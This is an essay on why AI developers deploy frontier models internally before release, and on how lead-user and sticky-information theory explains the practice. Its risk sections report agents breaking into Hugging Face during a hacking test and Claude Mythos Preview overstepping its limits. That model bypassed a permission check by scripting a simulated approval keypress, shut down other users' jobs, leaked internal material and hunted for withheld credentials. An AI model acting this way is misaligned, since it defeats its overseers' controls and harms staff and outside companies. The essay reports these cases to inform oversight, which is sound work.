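# Why AI developers use their best models internally first, and how oversight can follow

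## What internal deployment is and how it differs from public release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not anyone outside can use it. External deployment makes the system available to customers, selected partners or the public. The distinction matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff at these companies write code and run experiments with models that customers cannot yet buy, sometimes for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early survey of the subject from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it in 2023.

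### One model's path from training to release

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, first on huge amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process rewards the better attempts. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. A late snapshot can already write code or answer questions, so a model becomes useful to its developers some time before they finish it.

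OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI wrote about several of the stages as they happened. A security incident that did not involve Astra interrupted some of its training. AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI did not find out for a week (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then paused some of its largest training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring.

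Safety testing overlapped with training. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards for such a model even if only employees use it.

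OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, describes how Astra reached employees. The company introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use. These check whether a model stays within the limits its developers and users have set. OpenAI then deployed Astra under restrictions before making it more broadly available to employees as a coding agent. Internal deployment begins with the restricted period, when the first employees used the model. OpenAI gave no date for that period, so outsiders cannot calculate how long staff had Astra before customers did. The company also paused any Astra workloads that did not meet the new rules, which suggests that some were already running when the rules were introduced.

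Outside access came in stages too. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. On September 3, the model went to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days," according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on August 28.

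According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got access to the first early version on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, the company announced access for a small number of partners and decided against general release because of the model's hacking ability. Some models may therefore never reach public release. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release of Astra's successor because it fell short of safety standards, though canceling a release does not necessarily stop employees from using the model.

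### Where testing ends and use begins

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate development from internal deployment by asking whether the system is operational. In development, people are still building the tool. In internal deployment it performs tasks and generates value for the organization. Kwon and Casper also require that the system be available only inside the company, as do Stix and colleagues. That condition seems too narrow. Employees do not stop using a model on the day customers get it, and they may keep permissions that no customer has, so it makes more sense to count their use as internal deployment both before and after release. (Legislators draw the line in other places again, and some rules depend on whether a product has reached the market.)

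Tests that use real work tasks are harder to classify. Before employees could use Mythos Preview in their coding tools, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen checks. One check replayed a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents. This still counts as development, because no engineer was waiting for the answers and no product depended on them. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Running the same prompts becomes internal deployment once somebody keeps the results, for instance by adding the code to the company's software. On this reading, letting ten engineers use the model in their work is internal deployment, even if the company calls it a pilot.

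Anthropic's 24-hour check found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders approved the model for internal use. Anthropic later wrote that the most concerning behavior emerged only in monitored use by staff, for several reasons. Automated tests struggle to imitate very long work sessions, the worst actions are so rare that seeing one takes a great many sessions, and a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of a whole company's work. These are decent arguments for letting employees use a model before the public does, since otherwise customers would discover the problems. In making them, Anthropic also admits that the first weeks of internal use are themselves a test, run on the company's real systems.

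### What staff can do with a model that customers cannot

One set of weights can serve as several different products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. The two have identical weights, but Fable has extra filters. According to their joint system card, the filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and work on frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a filter goes to an older model. The filter on AI development covers work on, for example, software that trains a model across many machines, which is the kind of work Anthropic's own researchers do every day. Anthropic says this filter is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who may have weaker safeguards, a reason that does not apply to its own staff.

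Kwon and Casper report that frontier developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for internal research. Anthropic, for example, tested Mythos Preview's knowledge of biological weapons partly on a helpful-only version, because refusals would hide how much the model knows. Stix and colleagues expected safeguards to be weaker inside companies more generally, since safeguards often reduce capability, though they called this speculative. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which implies that the hacking test ran without them. With Astra, however, the company built its monitoring for unauthorized actions for internal use first and then adapted it for customers, so models used internally can refuse less and still be monitored more closely.

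Internal and public systems differ in access at least as much as in behavior. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal research agent may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, the long computations on large clusters of chips that produce new models. Employees can also rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other tools. Stix and colleagues also considered a system with permission to alter its own training and oversight, or those of its successors. In April 2025 they knew of no public evidence about what permissions companies actually granted.

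Some evidence has appeared since, most of it about models that direct other models. Anthropic employees have Mythos Preview assign parts of a task to subagents, which are AI agents working under it. Staff reported that it handled subagents' wrong conclusions well, following up until it had good grounds for the overall result. Anthropic's monitoring also found cases, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, where it had started subagents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. In one case, the software had blocked an earlier version of the model from launching an agent with its permission checks switched off. The model then launched an agent with the checks on and wrote a script that simulated the keypress a person was supposed to make to approve its request.

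### Models that help build models

A model with access to training code can also speed up its developer's research, which brings the next model forward. If that model is better at research, the one after it arrives sooner still. This process is called recursive self-improvement when AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs, with less and less human work. Whether the process would keep accelerating or slow down depends on how much each generation adds to research compared with how much harder the next advance has become.

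The loop requires AI R&D automation, which is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. This automation comes in degrees. An engineer who has a model write a script to clean up some data has automated a little of the work and still makes all the important decisions. Astra's training went further. OpenAI told Axios that, for the first time, other models had played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI aims to go further still, and Kwon and Casper cite chief executive Sam Altman's goals of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

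Kwon and Casper seem right to conclude from this that internal deployment is upstream of external deployment, because what a company does with its models in private shapes what the public gets later, and when. Stix and colleagues worry that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could pass that flaw to its successor before anyone noticed, if the developer had used it to work on that successor.

### Harm without a release

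In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made the case for worrying about this period in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Safety policies at the time, and the work of outside evaluators including METR, centered on testing models before public release. METR compared this approach to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main danger is to the user. But even before release, a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it. METR thought dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology were better comparisons, because security rules apply to them long before anyone puts them to use. It still considered testing before release necessary, mainly to guard against malicious customers, but argued that such testing comes too late for three kinds of harm.

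An employee needs only access and a motive to misuse an internal model. The employee may have a version that refuses almost nothing, and testing just before release cannot prevent misuse that happened months earlier. Stix and colleagues describe a subtler possibility, in which an employee secretly alters the next model's training data to make that model and its successors loyal to the employee. METR presented insider misuse as a risk but cited no case of it.

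Unintended actions by the model were also mostly hypothetical when METR wrote, but Anthropic has since observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It posted an employee's internal technical material on a public web page. Several times it searched for passwords and access keys that the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic was fairly confident that these were reckless ways of finishing an assigned task and found no sign of a hidden goal, which makes them milder than the sabotage METR had in mind. But the company conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff. The Hugging Face break-in, which came out of a test, was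 worse in one respect because it harmed another company.

Model weights can be stolen even if nobody is using the model, and whoever copies them can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. METR pointed out that a developer can end the risks of public access by withdrawing the model, and the risks of internal use by telling staff to stop, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a determined and well-resourced state attacker could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such attackers were making this a priority. METR acknowledged that secrecy offers a little protection, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. Secrecy also leaves everyone else unaware that there is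 a model to worry about.

At a minimum, METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began withholding new models from staff until the models had passed a round of alignment tests, though employees still got them before customers did. That leaves open why internal use comes first and what oversight by the companies themselves, outside evaluators or governments can do about it.

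## What research on lead users found

Research on user innovation, the development of products or processes by people who will use them rather than sell them, suggests one possible reason why AI developers use their models before selling them. Eric von Hippel, a management researcher at MIT, began publishing on the subject in the 1970s, when most researchers and managers assumed that manufacturers invented what they sold. *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) brings together his studies of nine fields. In some of them, users had invented most of the important products, and manufacturers had later made them more reliable and sold them.

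### Laboratories and factories

The first study, published in 1976, covered four laboratory instruments: the gas chromatograph, the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, the ultraviolet spectrophotometer and the electron microscope. Von Hippel asked experts among both users and manufacturers which later changes had significantly improved each instrument's performance. For the electron microscope he also compiled a list of minor improvements, partly from manufacturers' catalogs. Including the four original instruments, the sample came to 111 innovations. He and his students then traced who had first built a working version of each one. A version counted as working once a scientific journal had published data from it.

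Users had built the first working version of 77% of the innovations whose origin the team could establish, and manufacturers had built the rest. The users' share was higher for major improvements (82%) than for minor ones (70%). Most of the users behind the major improvements were university scientists. Felix Bloch, a physicist at Stanford, suggested that spinning a sample rapidly inside an NMR spectrometer would average out irregularities in the magnetic field and give more detailed results. Two of his students built a spinner and showed that it worked. Engineers from Varian Associates, then the only manufacturer of NMR equipment, went to look at it and had a commercial version on the market by December 1954. In other cases, a manufacturer built the first version. The early electron microscopes ran on batteries, and one laboratory needed a roomful of them and a full-time technician to maintain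 them. Siemens replaced the batteries with a power supply in 1939, but its voltage was less steady. An engineer at RCA largely solved that problem, and RCA included his design in its first production microscope in 1941.

The journal rule probably favored users a little, since university scientists publish routinely and a company with a working prototype has less reason to. Von Hippel checked whether manufacturers had been inventing the same things independently. Most of those selling a user's invention told him they had started from the user's device, and in 28 of 36 cases the commercial version worked on the same technical principle. The record is also incomplete, because people remembered minor improvements poorly and the team could not establish who had made 17 of them. Even if manufacturers had made all 17, users would still account for 65% of the total.

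University scientists are unusual customers, so von Hippel next studied factory equipment. His 1977 study covered the equipment for making silicon semiconductors and for assembling printed circuit boards, which connect the components in most electronic products. The users were mostly companies that ran production lines, and he counted an innovation only if somebody had used it in commercial production. Of the 43 equipment innovations whose origin he could establish, users had developed 29 (67%), equipment manufacturers nine, and the two together five. Users had also developed every improvement in the sample that only required operating existing machines in a new way.

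Both studies included only innovations that succeeded. The instrument improvements had all reached the market, and nearly every company that could use the factory improvements had adopted them within a few years. The figures therefore show who first built the successful innovations, but not how often users' inventions fail or whether a user with a promising idea is any more likely to succeed than a manufacturer with one. The selection could also understate users' contribution, because a study of what the whole industry adopted would miss a better machine that a factory kept secret.

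Von Hippel and his students used the same methods in seven more fields and got very different results. The percentages leave out innovations whose origin the researchers could not establish.

| Field | Innovations studied | Users | Manufacturers | Suppliers, joint efforts and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery for pultrusion (making fiber-reinforced plastic parts) | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Scientific instruments | 111 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
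| Semiconductor and circuit-board processes | 49 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Equipment using thermoplastics | 14 | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Equipment using industrial gases | 12 | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Wire termination equipment | 20 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Engineering plastics | 5 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Plastics additives | 16 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Tractor shovels | 16 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

Some of these samples are tiny, and von Hippel chose several of the fields because he or his students already knew the technology, so the average of the column for users is not a reliable estimate of their share of all innovation. But the fields differ enough to rule out a general rule that users invent first. Von Hippel explains the differences by arguing that the innovator tends to be whoever expects to profit most from the innovation, which in some fields is the manufacturer.

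### The two conditions

Most users never invent anything, even in fields where users innovate. Von Hippel's account of which users do began as an answer to a problem in market research. He argued in *Lead Users* (1986) that most potential customers in fast-moving fields lack the experience to say what they will need from a very new product.

Von Hippel drew on psychology experiments about how familiarity limits problem-solving. In one from 1942, people had to measure out water using jars of different sizes. Of those who had first learned a complicated method, 81% kept using it on problems that had a much simpler solution, while nobody in the comparison group did. In another experiment, people could solve a problem only by bending a paper clip into a hook, and they were less likely to think of this if they had just seen the clip holding papers together. Customers have the same difficulty when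 a researcher asks them about a product that does not exist yet. Von Hippel thought this mattered little for steel or cars, because new products resemble the old ones. In high technology, customers' experience can be out of date before the product is finished.

He proposed asking lead users instead. A lead user meets two conditions:

1. The user has a need that will become general in the market, but has it months or years before most other users do.
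2. The user stands to benefit significantly from a solution.

The first condition is about knowledge, which lead users have because they already work in situations that others will meet only later. They are no better than anyone else at imagining the unfamiliar. Such users exist because new technology spreads slowly. Von Hippel cited a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of 12 important innovations in coal, steel, brewing and the railroads. In three quarters of cases, it took more than 20 years for all the major firms to adopt the innovation.

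The second condition is that the user expects a large benefit from a solution. Such a user will put more effort into finding one, and may have a working prototype by the time a market researcher calls. Both conditions are necessary for the theory to be useful to a manufacturer. A company that meets a problem before the rest of the market but finds it only a minor nuisance can describe the problem, but probably won't have built anything to solve it. If the need is severe but unique to one company, that company may build something that nobody else wants to buy.

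### A test with circuit-board software

Von Hippel and his colleague Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. They described the work in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (Urban and von Hippel, 1986), a working paper that became a journal article in 1988. They first looked for the trend on which some users might be ahead by telephoning companies, asking who their best expert was, and interviewing the experts. They identified the trend as rising density, with engineers fitting more components onto each board to make products smaller, cheaper and faster.

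They then drew names at random from the members of a professional association and from a supplier's list of current and potential customers. Of about 178 people who qualified, 136 completed a questionnaire. Three questions measured how far along the density trend each firm was: how many layers of wiring its boards had, how narrow the wires were, and whether it soldered components directly to the surface of the board. Four others measured expected benefit indirectly, including how satisfied the firm was with commercial software and whether it had built its own system.

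The suppliers had expected few customers to build their own systems, because of the cost and expertise involved, but 23% of the firms had done so. One had spent more than 25 person-years on its system. The 23% is a share of firms that already used specialized design software, and the sample of association members and a supplier's customers probably overrepresents the more enthusiastic ones, so the figure is weak evidence about electronics companies in general.

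Urban and von Hippel separated lead users from the rest using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar answers. They identified 38 lead users and 98 others. Among the lead users, 87% had built their own software, compared with 1% of the others.

That contrast is partly circular as evidence that lead users innovate. The cluster analysis formed the groups using several answers from each firm, including whether it had built its own software, and Urban and von Hippel calculated that this answer was by far the most important for telling the groups apart. When they divided the firms into three groups instead of two, every firm in the lead-user group had built its own system and no firm in the other two had.

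The other differences between the groups are more informative. The lead users' boards averaged 7.1 layers, against 4.0 for everyone else, and the lead users had started designing boards by computer in 1973 on average, seven years earlier than the rest. They were also less satisfied with commercial products. So, as the theory predicts, the firms that built their own software tended to be ahead of the others and to want something better. But being ahead was not enough to make a firm build its own software. In the division into three groups, one group of 57 firms all soldered components to the surface, then a new technique, and none had built their own software.

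### Whether ordinary users wanted the same thing

A manufacturer also needs to know whether other customers would buy what lead users develop. Urban and von Hippel invited experts from five lead-user firms near MIT, including Bell Labs and Raytheon, to specify the best design system that anyone could build with current technology. The group could include only features that at least one of the five had already put into practice. Urban and von Hippel then sent one-page descriptions of three systems to 173 of the people they had originally contacted. The three were the experts' design, the best commercial product, and a system that a lead user had built for laying out curved boards, which fit inside oddly shaped products. The descriptions were labeled only with letters, and respondents compared the three systems with the one they already had.

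Of those who answered, 79% chose the experts' design first. About 10% preferred their current system, 7% the curved-board system and 5% the commercial product. Among respondents the researchers could classify, 92% of lead users and 81% of the others put the experts' design first, so it appealed to ordinary users nearly as much as to firms like those that had designed it. Few respondents wanted the curved-board system, which the researchers had included to detect people who would say yes to anything new. It was a clever solution to a need that never became general.

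Only 71 people returned answers complete enough to analyze, and people who liked the new designs may have been more willing to reply. Urban and von Hippel found little difference between early and late replies (77% of early respondents and 71% of late ones chose the experts' design). That is some reassurance, but it doesn't show what the people who never replied would have chosen. A more serious problem is that the comparison somewhat favored the experts' design. It combined the best features of several in-house systems, and although nobody had built the combination, the description gave it the same $150,000 price as its rivals. Most people would choose more features for the same money. Even at twice the price, though, respondents preferred the experts' design to the commercial product, so the invented price can't explain the whole result. Urban and von Hippel also acknowledged that they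 never asked ordinary users to design a system, so we can't know from this test whether lead users were better at this than anyone else would have been.

Computervision, which sold this kind of software, paid for part of the research. It's hard to see how that would have biased the result, since the best commercial product got the fewest first choices.

### Later evidence and criticism

Drawing on more studies than were available earlier, von Hippel (2005) reported in *Democratizing Innovation* that between 10% and nearly 40% of users develop or modify products, depending on the study. He noted that about half of the studies had not set out to measure how common this was, so the range is only a rough guide. One study he described sampled users of the security features in Apache, a widely used program for running websites, and found that 19% had modified the software to suit their needs.

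Some of this later work also scored users instead of sorting them into two groups. Von Hippel and Nikolaus Franke measured how strongly users showed the characteristics of a lead user and compared this with how attractive their inventions were likely to be to the wider market. Across 30 innovations, users with higher scores tended to have more attractive inventions, and the scores accounted for 28% of the variation in attractiveness. This is a better test than the software study's comparison of 87% with 1%, although the sample is small. The two measures also overlap somewhat, because attractiveness included how general demand for the invention was likely to become, and lead users are defined partly by having needs that will become general.

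As evidence accumulated, researchers made larger claims about user innovation. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by users* presents it as able to displace producer innovation in many parts of the economy. In *Users as innovators*, Trott, Van Der Duin and Hartmann (2013) thought such enthusiasm was excessive. They accepted that lead users contribute to innovation but saw conceptual, methodological and empirical weaknesses in the theory. They also cited Lüthje and Herstatt, who had described empirical findings as scarce and pointed out that users had not developed the most radical innovations of the previous 35 years.

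It has become harder to complain that research is scarce. Bradonjic, Franke and Lüthje (2018), in *Decision-makers' underestimation of user innovation*, counted 56 articles on the subject in a single journal, *Research Policy*, over ten years. As their title suggests, they thought the real problem was that managers and policymakers gave users too little credit. The number of articles does not show how good the evidence is, and the two camps overlap. Lüthje has written on both sides of the argument, and he, Herstatt and Franke have all written papers with von Hippel. More replication by people outside this group would help.

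The point about radical innovations is harder to answer, and von Hippel's early data help only partly. Users built the first version of all four scientific instruments he studied, none of which was a small refinement. He also credited users with three ideas that had changed electronics manufacturing across the industry, including using silicon instead of germanium for semiconductors and the printed circuit board. But he came across these while looking for something else and did not collect a proper sample. The critics seem right that nobody should assume users lead on the biggest advances. There is better evidence that in some fields users with urgent and early needs build important products before manufacturers do.

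### When the user is also the manufacturer

Silicon semiconductors came from Bell Labs and Texas Instruments. Von Hippel classified both as users because they used the manufacturing process themselves, even though Texas Instruments sold semiconductors. In his terms, a user expects to benefit from using an innovation and a manufacturer from selling it, so the same company can be either, depending on the innovation. His standard example is Boeing, which is a manufacturer of aircraft and a user of machine tools.

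Unlike Boeing, which manufactures one product and uses another, a frontier developer manufactures and uses the same product. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra, and its employees were writing code with the model before customers could buy it. When OpenAI improves Astra's coding, it can expect to gain as both a manufacturer and a user.

Von Hippel's findings may not apply to such companies. Most of the innovators he studied had only one role, and he wrote that firms with several roles needed separate research, which might or might not reveal the same principles. His method for predicting who will innovate also assumes that firms cannot easily change roles, but an AI developer can do so simply by deciding whether to give customers access to a model.

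The closest cases in his early data come from the factory study, where he traced how 24 pieces of user-built equipment reached the market. In two of them, a company that used such equipment began making it for others, and both times the first sale came four years after the invention. When a user instead gave an equipment maker the design along with an order, the average was one year. Two cases are too few to support a rule, but they show that a company can use an invention for years before anyone sells it.

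The theory is also hard to apply to AI because von Hippel asked who had built something first, and for a frontier model that is the developer, whether it built the model for its own staff or for customers. A more useful test is whether developers first build the abilities their own researchers need, and whether the market later wants the same ones. Coding agents are a plausible example, since software companies everywhere can use them. An agent that plans and launches training runs may be more like the system for curved circuit boards, valuable to the company that built it and to very few others.

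## Why a developer can profit from using a tool before selling it

A company that both uses and sells a tool can recover the cost of building it in two ways. In *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, Baldwin and von Hippel (2011) worked out when use alone, or sale alone, would cover that cost. Their model needs some additions before it fits an AI developer, but it is a good guide to the costs that a seller must bear but a user can avoid.

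### The user's test and the seller's test

The model compares the value an innovator expects from a new design with four costs. Design cost covers working out what the thing should do and how to make it do that. Communication cost covers moving information about the design between organizations. Production cost covers turning the design into something usable. Transaction cost covers protecting the design and getting paid for it, which can involve secrecy, patents, contracts and billing. To keep the algebra simple, Baldwin and von Hippel subtract production and transaction costs from the value at the start and call the remainder *v*.

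A user should innovate if *v* > *d*, where *d* is the design cost. Communication cost drops out because the same organization designs and uses the tool. Larger users gain more because small savings add up over a large operation. Suppose a machine costs $60,000 to design and saves one cent on every part. A factory that makes ten million parts a year recovers the cost in about seven months, while a factory that makes one million needs six years. Frontier developers are very large users. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot, so a model that made this spending 1% more productive would be worth about $190 million a year to the company.

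A producer should innovate if *pQ* > *d* + *c*, where *p* is what the producer keeps from each sale after production and transaction costs, *Q* is the number of sales, *d* is the design cost, and *c* is the communication cost. A producer can spread the design cost over many buyers, so it can afford designs that no single user could justify. But it has to find out what those buyers want and tell them what it has made.

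In the model, a user will buy a tool instead of building one if a producer's price is lower than the user's own design cost. Frontier developers are less able to buy than most companies because their best potential suppliers are also their competitors. For example, Fable 5 has a filter on AI development, so a rival can't simply buy Anthropic's best help with that work.

The same tool can pass both tests, and neither predicts whether the developer will use it or sell it first. Baldwin and von Hippel also define a producer as a firm that gets no direct use from its design, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument that internal use normally comes first therefore extends their model. It depends on how large the seller's extra costs are and how long it takes to deal with them.

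### Knowledge that is hard to move

Communication costs are high when information is "sticky." *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the recipient as well as the information.

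Some information is sticky because the people who have it can't put it into words or don't realize that it matters. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who said that a copy of a gravitational-wave detector might fail because nobody had thought to mention that a technician always weighed down the glued parts with a physics journal. Such transfers can be expensive even when both sides cooperate. The economist David Teece studied 26 projects that moved technology between countries and found that transferring the know-how accounted for 19% of project costs on average, with a range from 2% to 59%.

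Information can also be hard to transfer because there is so much of it. Von Hippel and his colleague Marcie Tyre followed engineers as they diagnosed 27 failures in machines that assembled circuit boards. The factory was two or three hours' travel from the laboratory that had designed the machines, and the engineers moved the work between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and sometimes seven times. No single fact about the factory was very hard to send to the laboratory, but the engineers could not tell which facts they needed until they had tried things on site.

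An AI company that uses its own model for research avoids most of this transfer of information. Its researchers know the private codebase, including its undocumented parts, and they know which failures in a training run matter. When the model makes a mistake, they can show it to the people who trained the model without asking anyone to sign a confidentiality agreement. An outside supplier would have to learn all this first, and the company would have to let the supplier see its code. Von Hippel's (1998) review of his own work, *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information*, reports early evidence that stickiness, the difficulty of transferring information, affects where people solve problems. That work long predates language models, so applying it to AI research is an inference, though the conditions look very similar.

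Outside AI research, sticky information favors the customer. A hospital knows far more about its needs than OpenAI does. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One researcher at a frontier company thought the companies had strong reasons to sell their models, because they have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI."

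Makers of custom computer chips had the same problem. They used to design each chip from a customer's description, build an expensive prototype, and start again when it turned out to be wrong. Later they put their knowledge of the manufacturing process into design software and let customers do the designing. Von Hippel explains that it made sense to transfer the manufacturer's knowledge rather than the customer's because every customer needed the same facts about manufacturing, while the facts about any one application were useful only once. Selling access to a general AI model works in much the same way, since customers adapt it with their own instructions and data. The developer and the customer then have less to explain to each other. So sticky information is a good explanation of why AI companies apply models to their own research early, but not a good one of why they would keep a finished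 model from a hospital.

### What it costs to let customers in

Baldwin and von Hippel suggest marketing expenses as a rough measure of what a producer spends on communicating with customers. OpenAI spent nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, about 18% of its roughly $34 billion in total spending, according to Financial Times figures relayed by The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). OpenAI would need almost none of that to persuade its own engineers to try a new model. But the figure covers every product for a whole year, and a company that already has hundreds of millions of customers will spend far less than this on telling them about one more model.

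Customers also expect a finished product. An employee may put up with a coding agent that crashes or has no manual, because they can message its developers for help. A paying customer wants the agent to be available at all hours, with clear billing and responsive support. A flawed early product can also do lasting damage, whereas only staff would know about the flaws in an internal tool. The British company De Havilland brought its Comet jet into commercial service about six years before Boeing's 707, but the design had technical and commercial flaws. Teece argues in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that the sunk investment and lost reputation kept De Havilland from switching to the kind of design that won.

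Safeguards are another large difference between internal use and sale. A company knows who its employees are, can see what they do with a model, and can fire them. It knows much less about its customers, some of whom may be criminals. Internal use needs safeguards too, but checking a model for use by colleagues is easier and faster than building filters that stop a few customers from doing harm while letting millions of others do ordinary work.

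Selling also adds legal risk, because a customer who loses money or comes to harm may sue. Baldwin and von Hippel treat regulation as a form of transaction cost, and note that drugs, aircraft and cars must meet heavy safety requirements before they reach the market. Keeping a system in-house reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even an internal test can harm another company, as one harmed Hugging Face.

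Production is the one cost that internal use does little to reduce. Baldwin and von Hippel wrote that digital products cost very little to produce because they only need to be copied. This is less true of AI models, because every answer takes computing power. OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, which TechSpot attributes mainly to the cost of running models for users. An employee's request takes computing power just as a customer's does, so the company has to decide which to serve.

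### Imitators and competitors

Even a successful product can earn its inventor very little. In the early 1970s the British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which Teece calls the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece explains such cases by how easily others can imitate the invention and by who controls the complementary assets, meaning what an invention needs to make money, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales service. If imitation is easy, much of the profit tends to go to companies that have those assets, even if they didn't invent the product.

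He first published this argument in 1986. In Teece (2018), *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, he noted that it had covered new products, not improvements to a company's own processes. He also found that protection against imitation is often weak for digital businesses, and especially weak for what he calls enabling technologies, which other industries build on. AI was one of his examples. He wrote that the pioneers of such technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value.

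A company that uses its invention in-house has a better chance of keeping it secret. In his 1988 book, von Hippel observed that factories that develop new equipment can profit from it while keeping it hidden, whereas a manufacturer usually has to show it to buyers. Saving on the purchase price seemed to him to matter less to these factories than having better equipment than their competitors could get. Companies can protect process secrets of this kind fairly well, as they can the secrets of a few products that are hard to analyze, like Coca-Cola.

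An AI model sold over the internet is somewhere in between. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so customers can't take the model apart. But they can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that, partly for this reason, companies would keep their largest models to themselves and sell smaller ones distilled from them.

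A competitor can use a model to speed up its own research, even without copying it. Keeping a competitive advantage was the most common reason given for not releasing models that can do AI research, and it came up in 12 of the 25 interviews. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that a company in a winner-takes-all market has reason to keep its strongest systems away from its competitors. A developer loses its advantage this way only when the tool it sells can help build its own successor. An AI company that sells an automated researcher helps its competitors build better models, whereas Boeing doesn't help anyone build aircraft when it sells a plane to an airline.

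It is less clear how many researchers expect companies to act this way. According to the interview study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the body of the paper, of the 20 who gave a clear view on a similar question, half expected internal use and a fifth expected public release. The sample was also far from random (182 invitations led to 25 interviews), so the study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for its totals.

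Research on users shows that they often give their inventions away, which might seem to point the other way. Von Hippel (2005) calls this free revealing. Between 1850 and 1875, English ironmakers told one another about furnace improvements at professional meetings. Mine engineers in Cornwall published their modifications to steam engines in a monthly journal. Libraries that had modified their search software shared 56% of the changes and had no objection to sharing the rest. Innovators may gain a better reputation or get improvements back from others. They also often have little to lose, since patents are weak in most industries and secrets leak. A 1985 study of 100 American firms found that details of a new product or process generally got out within about a year.

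Users share less when they compete with each other. Of four groups of sports enthusiasts, members of the two in which competition mattered were less willing to share their equipment designs, though still quite willing. Companies that built Linux into their products shared their changes to the common software, but held back some of the code for their own equipment and released much of the rest only after a delay. The ironmakers were competitors too, so rivalry doesn't rule out sharing. But AI developers have more to lose by sharing than the ironmakers did, because a model is both their product and their research equipment. If secrets last about a year, keeping a model in-house gives a developer a temporary lead, which is a reason to start using the model immediately.

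### Build, use or sell

For a company that is both user and seller, these costs enter into three separate decisions.

1. **Build** the model if the expected benefit from internal use plus the expected income from sales, after all selling costs, exceeds the cost of building it.
2. **Use** it internally if the benefit exceeds the extra cost of running and supervising it inside the company.
3. **Sell** it if the income exceeds the cost of release, the losses to competitors, and the value of whatever else the company could do with the same computing power.

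The cost of building matters only in the first decision, whether to build the model. Once the company has spent that money, it should consider only what it can still gain or lose. So a developer may build a model mainly for its customers, with no hope of recovering billions of dollars through internal use, and still use it first. The theory doesn't require AI companies to be lead users in the full sense, who build things because they need them.

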